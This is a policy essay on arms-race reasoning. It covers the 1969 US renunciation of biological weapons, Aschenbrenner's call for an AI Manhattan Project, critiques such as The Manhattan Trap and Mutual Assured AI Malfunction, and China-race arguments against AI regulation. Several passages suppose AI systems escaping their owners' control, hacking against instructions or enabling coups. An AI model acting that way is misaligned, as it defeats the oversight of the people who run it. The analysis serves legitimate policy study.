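Nathan Sears, who argued that great powers fail to control such dangers when the national framing prevails, counted the biological weapons treaty as at least a partial success for the humanity framing. The case partly fits his theory, since the balance between the superpowers was fairly stable and the president's adviser listened to an advocate of restraint. But the humanity framing appears mostly in Nixon's public statement. In private, officials reasoned about American interests throughout, and they reached the decision through an ordinary policy review, without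 declaring an emergency. The national framing can evidently lead to restraint when restraint serves the national interest.

Meselson said openly that this was an American interest. He wanted strategic weapons to stay so expensive that only the United States, or failing that only its friends, could afford them. This is a fair example of what worries Hobson and Corry, powerful states presenting their own interests as humanity's. But most people are safer without cheap anthrax bombs, which suggests that the practice is not always harmful.

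His argument is nearly the opposite of the race argument, which holds that the rival will go ahead regardless and that whoever arrives first is protected. Meselson thought that other countries' choices depended partly on what the leading power did, and that arriving first gave no protection, because germs cannot destroy an enemy's missiles or stop its germs. A lead is also worth much less if others can copy the result cheaply, whereas a rich country can hope to stay ahead in an expensive technology, as American officials hoped to do with the hydrogen bomb.

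This reasoning was mainly about weaker states. It gave the Soviet Union, which had its own scientists and hydrogen bombs, little reason to stop.

### The convention and the Soviet programme

Britain presented a draft treaty on biological weapons in Geneva in July 1969. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, then accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, quotes this wording. The British draft would also have banned research aimed at producing biological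 weapons, but the final text does not.

The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The US government's Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had already warned in 1969 that the British draft offered no assurance of compliance and that the United States could not detect violations on its own. A germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, so it is harder to detect than a hydrogen bomb programme, which Fermi and Rabi had expected a test to reveal.

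The Soviet Union signed the treaty on the first day but violated it on a huge scale. In about 1973 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of an expanded weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Meselson himself found their account plausible for several years, until he led an investigation there in the 1990s that traced the deaths to the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

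The strongest objection to treating 1969 as a success is that the Soviet Union built the largest germ weapons programme in history after the United States had stopped its own and the Soviets had promised to stop theirs. People who hoped the Soviets would reciprocate American restraint, or thought signing a treaty would bind a secretive government, were wrong.

It is much less clear that an American programme would have prevented this. The Soviets had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and they did not stop during the 26 years when the Americans had a programme too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had hidden their work better. If he is right, many of the people running the Soviet programme were spurred on by an American one they thought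 still existed. After the Americans had given up their programme, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped to persuade Soviet leaders to expand theirs by warning that the West was ahead in molecular biology, a field that also badly needed their money.

The United States might have gained something by holding out for inspections. It kept its chemical weapons, and in 1993 it signed a chemical weapons treaty that provides for inspections. But that took more than twenty years and the end of the Cold War, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused inspectors. Without the convention, the Soviet germ programme would not have violated any treaty.

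The 1969 reviewers had also considered the possibility of Soviet cheating. They wrote that once the United States had limited itself to research, it would be in no more danger with the British treaty than without it. American nuclear weapons would deter a Soviet germ attack either way. The decision therefore did not depend on Soviet honesty, and the violation does not show that it was a mistake. This reasoning would not justify unverified restraint on a technology that could give a cheating rival a decisive advantage.

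The record among weaker states, the ones Meselson worried about most, is mixed. Iraq signed the convention in 1972, but by 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. South Africa, also a member, ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s. Far more countries could have built such weapons than are known to have tried. Meselson told Statecraft that it was very hard to know whether more would have done so without the treaty, because the main obstacle is the decision to begin, which nobody can predict.

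Meselson thinks a treaty without verification is still worth having because, as a former Soviet negotiator explained to him, someone from the foreign ministry can then ask a government committee discussing a secret weapon what will happen if the other side finds out. That question did not stop the Soviet leadership in the 1970s. Meselson would also like to see inspections, provided they are not so easy to evade that they encourage cheating. Diplomats tried for years to add them to the convention, until the United States abandoned the talks in 2001. The American drug industry's trade association had opposed visits to its members' factories. Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, later told Meselson over lunch that the company would have welcomed the visits.

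## Situational Awareness and the call for an AI Manhattan Project

Matthew Meselson had argued that a leading power could slow the spread of a dangerous technology by declining to develop it. Leopold Aschenbrenner came to nearly the opposite conclusion about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control such systems until the company fired him in April 2024. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he said he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that warned superintelligence was close and hard to control, and concluded that the United States had to build it first.

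### The essay's argument

Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work as well as a person, would exist by 2027. Companies would then use it for AI research. *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives his estimate that superintelligence would follow about a year later.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that a country one to three years ahead in superintelligence could have a military advantage as decisive as that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own, which he attributed to a technological lead of twenty or thirty years. He thought a country ahead in superintelligence might even be able to find and disable an enemy's nuclear submarines and missile launchers, which would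 end nuclear deterrence.

American companies were ahead in 2024, but Aschenbrenner did not expect their lead to last. He wrote that China could already make AI chips with performance per dollar only two or three times worse than Nvidia's. In ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal American methods because security at the laboratories was poor. He admitted, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), but he wanted the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

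He also takes the danger from the technology itself seriously. In *Situational Awareness*, a chapter-by-chapter summary published by For Our Posterity, he calls controlling superhuman AI an unsolved but solvable problem, and says that things could easily go wrong if progress were very fast. He argues that a country two months ahead of its rival would not dare to slow down, but one two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by stopping for six months at a critical moment to work on safety. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because a state that broke it might gain a decisive advantage before the others could respond.

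He therefore wanted the United States to guard its laboratories, build quickly, and use its lead to impose safety rules on everyone else, as he thought it had done with nuclear weapons. In *IV. The Project* he predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence.

This argument is more careful than most calls for a race, because it treats speed as a way to gain time for caution later. It also relies on more premises that could be wrong. An August 2024 critique in Lawfare challenged the timetable, arguing that if AGI was a decade away, researchers had a decade to work on safety and nobody needed to take desperate measures to win by 2027. That objection has become weaker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many people now expect AGI within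 ten years and that a few think it has already arrived. The other premises are harder to check, especially those about what China wants and what an American government would do with a lead.

Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, and it has more than $1.5 billion in assets, according to course notes from Aalborg University. Such a fund profits if investors come to share his view of how fast AI will advance. But he would also have had reason to start it if he simply believed what he wrote. Nor does the fund obviously need a government project, which might even take control of companies it had invested in.

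### The commission's recommendation and what followed

Others had predicted superintelligence before *Situational Awareness*, and *AI acceleration*, from the economics newsletter Faster, Please!, suggests the essay spread so widely because of what it said about national security. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* calls this the commission's top recommendation. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and priority for their orders under a system meant for urgent defence needs.

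The resemblance to the essay does not prove that the commissioners got the idea from it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called that year for democracies to stay ahead in AI. The recommendation also covered only half of Aschenbrenner's plan. The commissioners asked Congress to fund a race to AGI but made no provision for the slowdown near the end that was his main reason for thinking a race could be safe.

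Congress did not create the programme. President Donald Trump described AI development as a race, and *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes his declaration that "America is going to win it". In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, comparing it in his order to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission directed the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, but it did not put the government in charge of developing AGI. Private companies still owned the leading American models in late 2026.

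Other decisions went against the essay's advice. Aschenbrenner wanted much tighter security and a government that was serious about controlling AI. Early in 2025 a cost-cutting drive targeted all probationary federal employees, who according to Rendall and colleagues included most of the government's AI staff. The administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as evidence that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks the essay's forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected. The date Aschenbrenner gave for a government project has not yet passed, so that forecast could still come true.

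### When speed pays

The race argument compares two dangers. Let *w* be the amount by which going faster raises the chance of beating the rival, and *R* the loss if the rival wins. Let *a* be the amount by which going faster raises the chance of an accident, such as losing control of the AI, and *A* the loss from that accident. Speed pays only if

*w* × *R* > *a* × *A*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) give an example of this form. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. A government that cares above all about national survival may rate the two disasters as equally bad, say 100 points each. The expected loss is then 10 points from building and 20 from holding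 back, so the government builds, even though it accepts a one-in-ten chance of ending human life.

The 20 per cent could come from multiplying a 50 per cent chance that China is racing by a 40 per cent chance that it would succeed if it raced and the United States held back. If the chance that China is racing were 20 per cent instead, and nothing else changed, the expected loss from holding back would fall to 8 points, less than the 10 from building, and the government should wait. The answer changes at a 25 per cent chance that China is racing. People who agree about how dangerous the technology is can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they read Chinese policy differently.

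The example favours the sprint because in it, building first removes all the danger from China. If a sprint removed only half of that danger, *w* would be 10 per cent instead of 20, and even the original case would be a tie. The example also treats China's behaviour as fixed, but an American sprint could persuade China to start its own. Officials looking at the evidence a year later would then find a real race and conclude that they had been right to hurry. Before starting, they would need to ask how likely China is to race if the United States does not.

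A frightening demonstration can raise both sides of the comparison. Suppose a test shows that a new model can break into almost any computer system. *R* goes up because it now seems much worse for a rival to have such a model first, and *A* goes up because an accident with it would also be worse. If both double, the inequality gives the same answer as before, but everyone has more at stake. Supporters of a sprint and of a halt can each cite the test as evidence for what they already wanted.

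The details of the demonstration should matter more than they usually do in these arguments. A model that breaks into systems on its operators' instructions is mostly evidence of what a rival could do with a similar model. If the model does so against instructions, that is better evidence about accidents and should move opinion towards caution. It also makes winning less attractive to a rival, who might lose control too. Either kind of demonstration could alert a foreign government that had not been paying attention, and so raise the chance of a race.

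### What models of a race found

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The less careful the winner is, the more likely a disaster becomes. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each team minds another's victory, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also grows when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see what it would gain by cutting corners. By this reasoning, a company that publishes an impressive test result may make a race more dangerous, even if it intends the result as a warning.

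In their model, a disaster is never worse for a team than total defeat by its worst enemy. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and ask when two states would choose to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. In the simplest case, the two states are evenly matched and the loser gets nothing. A safe victory scores 1, a safe defeat scores 0, and a catastrophe scores −*C*.

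If the states are fairly confident that the better-placed side will win, the paper's formulas imply that both race when *C* is below about 1.6, and that each pauses when *C* is above about 8.9, even if the other does not. Between those values, each state would rather pause if the other pauses but will race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. With twice as much uncertainty about who would win, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state is more willing to pause when it is less sure that racing would work.

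The model partly supports Aschenbrenner. A state with a long lead can pause without losing much, while states that are nearly equal are the most tempted to cut corners. But in the model, a pause by the leader can also make the state behind race harder, because it sees its one chance to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues show that a pause can be in a state's own interest, which many opponents of a pause deny. Their suggestion that the conditions for one may be close is less convincing. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and the creation of government safety institutes between 2023 and 2025, and a government can set up an institute without giving up much. The model also treats each state as a single rational decision-maker that chooses once. Two of the seven authors have an interest in the answer too, because they work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on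 developing superintelligence until it is safe, but anyone can check the paper's algebra.

### The securitization critique

Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, criticised the essay soon after it appeared, drawing on Nathan Sears's thesis that great powers tend to fail to control a danger to humanity when people present it as a matter of national survival. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to the race with China and only one clearly meant the danger AI poses to humanity. He concluded that Aschenbrenner had cast China as the main threat and the United States, or sometimes the free world, as the thing to protect.

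These counts are good evidence of emphasis, but not evidence that the emphasis was wrong, since China might really be the greater danger. Futerman's better argument is about Aschenbrenner's plan to use the lead to pause. To get money and authority for a crash programme, its supporters would have to convince the government that national survival depends on being first, and later convince it that it could safely stop for six months. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because its leaders carried on after they knew that Germany had no bomb.

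He also pointed out that if AGI is as expensive as Aschenbrenner says, it may arrive much later without a national project, so a government could delay it by not paying for one. This was a reasonable hope in 2024, but it depended on private investors being unable or unwilling to pay, and companies have since raised enormous sums.

### The Manhattan Trap

Futerman and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, then tried to refute the case for racing using its own assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they grant that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that both assumptions make a race more dangerous.

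If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. They might use cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres, gambling that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. If American security were poor, they could steal the results instead of attacking. Better security would preserve the American lead, but it would also remove theft as an alternative to attack. Aschenbrenner wants very tight security but says little about how a rival would react to it.

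The risk of losing control of the AI also rises. A decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in ability, because rivals could keep up with a slow one. A fast jump leaves little time to test whether methods of control still work, and an AI strong enough to defeat every rival army could also defeat its owner's. Finally, whoever controlled such a system would have as large an advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far easier, so American democracy could end even if the United States won the race.

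They call the result a *trust dilemma*. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should race if it expects the other to, but both do best by holding back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even rather poor inspections could provide enough assurance.

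That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a state expected 12 points from racing alone, it would race whatever the other did. Both states would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A president who trusts the country's engineers and does not expect China to attack might well value racing alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman are persuasive about the dangers, but a government would have to believe them before it saw the game as they do.

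They are also fairly optimistic about inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that satellites can see and inspectors could check without learning much about ordinary military AI. They acknowledge that this might change if developers found ways to use less computing power or spread the work over many sites. Rendall and colleagues think better methods will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If so, inspections would be only a temporary solution.

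### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote another critique with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats superintelligence as a matter of national security but rejects the commission's proposal. It describes the project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. It argues that satellites could easily see the compound and that China would not wait quietly for the project to succeed.

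"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes using the vulnerability of AI projects to sabotage as a deterrent. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each great power would know that rivals would sabotage any attempt to gain complete dominance through AI. A rival could bribe an insider to damage the training data, hack the cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The paper argues that this threat already exists, and that governments should make deterrence more stable by agreeing on warnings and putting data centres far from cities. Meanwhile, countries would keep competing in ordinary uses of AI and work together to keep dangerous systems from terrorists.

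Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how rivalry changes how much risk officials will accept. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton decided before the first atomic test that the chance of igniting the atmosphere must not exceed three in a million. They fear that leaders worried about losing an AI race might accept a risk above 10 per cent.

A national-security argument doesn't have to be an argument for speed, but it is doubtful that the threat of sabotage would work. Nuclear deterrence depends on everyone noticing an attack, whereas AI research advances gradually and no obvious line separates a normal project from a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough. They think a government might take the risk if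 a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, but by then it could be too late.

### Whether a lead would buy safety

Some readers of these critiques accept most of the dangers and still side with Aschenbrenner. They doubt that either government would agree to stop, and they would rather have safety-minded people inside a national project than outside it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose the project, also expect a voluntary moratorium to fail, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because neither side could check on the other. If restraint really is impossible, the fair comparison is between winning a race and losing one, not between a race and an ideal treaty.

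In terms of the inequality, this defence is that early speed can reduce the chance of a later accident, because the leader can stop and do the safety work. That could be true, but the leader would have to recognise the critical moment and be willing to stop. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues objected that Aschenbrenner had assumed an American government would make safety an important goal, while the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intended. They also found it unclear how Washington would get China to accept its safety rules without a war. Aschenbrenner could reply that a later government might behave better, but then the case for hurrying depends on who will be in power when the lead is large enough to allow a pause.

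His proposal to protect laboratories from theft survives these objections. It preserves a laboratory's lead without requiring anyone to build faster, so it raises *w* with little effect on *a*. It may frighten a rival, as Katzke and Futerman warn, but much less than a declared race would. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would need, adds that security can't be "bolted on later", because the necessary infrastructure takes years to build. A government that raced first and left security until later might end up funding research that its rival could steal.

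Rendall and colleagues think China is not clearly racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could push it into one. They say the United States would then risk losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. They note that other writers have called for international restrictions, which would depend on states accepting enough monitoring, but they suggest that steering AI's development may be more feasible than limiting what it can do. Their most practical suggestion is for the United States to do safety research and share the results, even with China. During the Cold War it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want a Soviet weapon to go off by mistake. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI more obedient may also make it more useful to an army, whereas those devices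 don't make a warhead more powerful. Sharing would therefore help most with methods for detecting a dangerous AI, and would be a harder choice with methods for making a powerful one follow orders.

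## The race with China as an argument against AI regulation

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to move quickly so that it could be careful later. Opponents of AI regulation also cite competition with China, but they use it to argue against being careful now. Few of them deny that AI is powerful. They say that regulation slows only the companies that obey it, that Chinese companies will not obey it, and that the technology is too important to let China lead. Warnings about what AI can do make that last claim more persuasive, even when the people who gave them wanted regulation.

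The argument is older than ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an early case from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told the Senate that restricting work such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. He was answering for the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The piece also repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

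### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, pay for independent audits and report safety incidents. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, developers who failed to comply would have faced substantial fines, and the state's attorney general could have enforced the law. Wiener described the bill to Fortune (2024) as a "light touch, basic safety bill".

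Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website called stopsb1047.com. According to Transformer, it urged Californians to contact their assembly members because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". China was one of several objections. Opponents also told Fortune that the bill was vague, that developers feared liability for what their customers did with a model, and that it would concentrate AI in a few rich companies. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, eight trade associations and think tanks complained that some of the bill's requirements went further than Europe's. Some critics had little obvious stake in the outcome. Even *Lies and deception*, an angry post about Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, names two writers who opposed the bill in good faith.

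OpenAI's letter to Wiener is a clearer example of citing a danger to oppose a rule. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of making the most capable models safe, but argued that the federal government should handle the risks because they included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and were therefore a matter of national security. It added that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". But Congress had passed no such framework. OpenAI relied instead on voluntary commitments, some pending bills and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked five months later.

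Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) doesn't mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give people "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in the national security side of AI. The veto is therefore poor evidence that the China argument worked, though Newsom may have had reasons he didn't write down. He noted at the start of the message that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and several members of Congress from his own party had asked him to veto the bill.

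OpenAI tried the argument on Newsom again the next year, when the legislature was considering a new bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wrote on the company's behalf that Chinese firms were unlikely to obey state laws and "will benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors". He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back California's aerospace industry. He also announced that OpenAI intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, which he said had requirements similar to many that California was considering. If OpenAI could accept those requirements from the EU without losing to China, it could presumably accept them from California. Its better complaint was about having to satisfy two sets of rules at once, which would be a problem even without Chinese competition.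 Newsom signed a narrower safety law, SB 53, that September.

### DeepSeek's R1 and Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. On the same day DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as o1, OpenAI's best public model. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

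R1 cannot have been the reason for the decision, because the Republican platform had promised six months earlier to repeal the order. Sacks was offering R1 as confirmation of the decision, but it is weak confirmation. The order's reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and DeepSeek's published figures imply that training the model underneath R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly a thirtieth as many. An American company could therefore have built R1 without reporting anything. OpenAI had also released o1 while the order was in force.

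R1 showed that an American lead could be very short, and Sacks was right that Chinese engineers were much closer than many Americans had assumed. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked when it came out in September 2024. But the release proved that giving a model more time to reason worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort, and R1 followed four months later. They conclude that when the leader speeds up, its rivals often do too. But Western countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because those depend on factories and on skills that are hard to copy. If AI is easier to copy, as R1 suggests, then removing a rule gains less than Sacks implied, because rivals soon make up the months it saves.

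### The submissions to the AI Action Plan

Early in 2025 the White House asked the public what an AI Action Plan should include, and OpenAI responded on 13 March. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counted more than 30 references to China in the response and found that OpenAI had invoked China in every policy proposal. OpenAI made five main requests, and competition with China justifies some of them much better than others.

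It wanted relief from state AI laws, with companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government. It argued, as it later did to Newsom, that Chinese firms gain when American firms have to comply with burdensome rules. Whether they gain depends on the law. A requirement to publish a safety plan takes some staff time, while a ban on releasing a model could delay a company by a year.

OpenAI wanted to keep training its models on copyrighted work without permission. It argued that Chinese developers would use the same material whatever American courts decided, and that the United States would lose its lead. Chinese developers probably would use the material. But copyright law could also let OpenAI use it and require the company to pay, and OpenAI didn't show that paying would make the United States lose its lead.

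The case for building data centres and power lines faster was the strongest, because computing power is the main American advantage and China builds power stations much faster. Competition with China was a weaker reason for the request that government agencies adopt AI more quickly. Faster adoption might well improve the agencies, and it would certainly bring AI companies some large customers, but it wouldn't do much to make American models better than Chinese ones. The last request was for a trade policy that promoted American AI abroad while keeping export controls on China.

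Google's submission used the same theme, describing a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

The White House published its plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. It began by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and recommended fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, more government purchasing and pressure on states not to regulate. It did not adopt the request on copyright. The plan resembles OpenAI's list, but Trump had ordered officials to remove obstacles to AI development in January, weeks before the companies submitted their requests. The companies were mostly asking the administration for what it already wanted, in language it already used.

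Congress was harder to persuade. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. One trade association leader called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, was still arguing at a conference in September that beating China had to come before regulating AI safety. At the same conference, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited the race as a reason to stop selling advanced chips to China, while Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Axios called the race "an all-purpose card" that people could use to support almost any position.

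### The money and the messengers

Some of the advertising came from the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds. In 2025 the group warned in Facebook and television ads that the United States was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates. Transformer reports that Leading the Future raised more than $100 million. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, gives a similar figure and lists other donors,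 including the AI company Perplexity. These round sums cover everything the committee does, and they don't show how much it spent on messages about China or whether those messages changed any votes.

Lobbyists have to disclose their income, so the figures for lobbying are more reliable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. In the last quarter they reported $37.2 million, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, but OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the largest increases. Anthropic has often asked for more rules, so the $130 million includes money spent both for and against regulation.

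Figures like these are easy to overinterpret. Google spent a record $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, while SB 1047 was going through its final votes. Google lobbied against that bill, as did Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. But Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) mentions a different bill in connection with the $10.7 million, one that would have made technology platforms pay news outlets.

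Companies also supplied most of the testimony. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach argues that their accounts of AI made stricter approaches look anything from infeasible to anti-American. Leach is a strong critic of the industry, and six hearings of one subcommittee are a small sample. But the finding fits the Cato Institute's argument that the public hears about a threat mostly from people who would gain from the response. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the president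 that America "Must Win the AI War".

People who worry about AI safety also have donors, and some of them have invoked the race with China too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research institutes that shaped Biden's restrictions on chip sales to China, and it has close links with Anthropic. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article on the industry's use of China as an argument.

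### The postponed order of May 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because it was exceptionally good at finding ways into computer systems. The White House responded by drafting an executive order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft, most of which directed government agencies to protect their own computers. The draft also called for a Treasury-led clearing house where companies and officials could work together to find and fix software flaws.

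Under the disputed part, the National Security Agency would use secret tests to decide which new models had dangerous hacking abilities. A company with such a model could choose to give the government access for up to 90 days before release. The draft stated that this part did not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives around him. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

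Sacks, who had stepped down as AI adviser in March, had called Trump that morning. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks had indicated earlier in the week that he would not oppose the order. He now warned that voluntary testing could work like a licensing system and delay new models, and that a later president could easily make the testing compulsory. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* adds that he said the order would hurt the United States in its race with China.

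Accounts of the other callers conflict. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies were developing advanced models, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's sources said that these two and Sacks had persuaded the White House against signing, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Opposition to the order was not industry-wide, since Anthropic and OpenAI had supported it.

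Trump gave China as his reason in public, but it may not have been the main one. One of Axios's sources said he "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Officials had also been arguing over which agency should test the models, and people in the industry couldn't see why the Treasury should lead on software flaws. A president who simply dislikes rules can still say he is protecting a lead over China, which sounds like a better reason.

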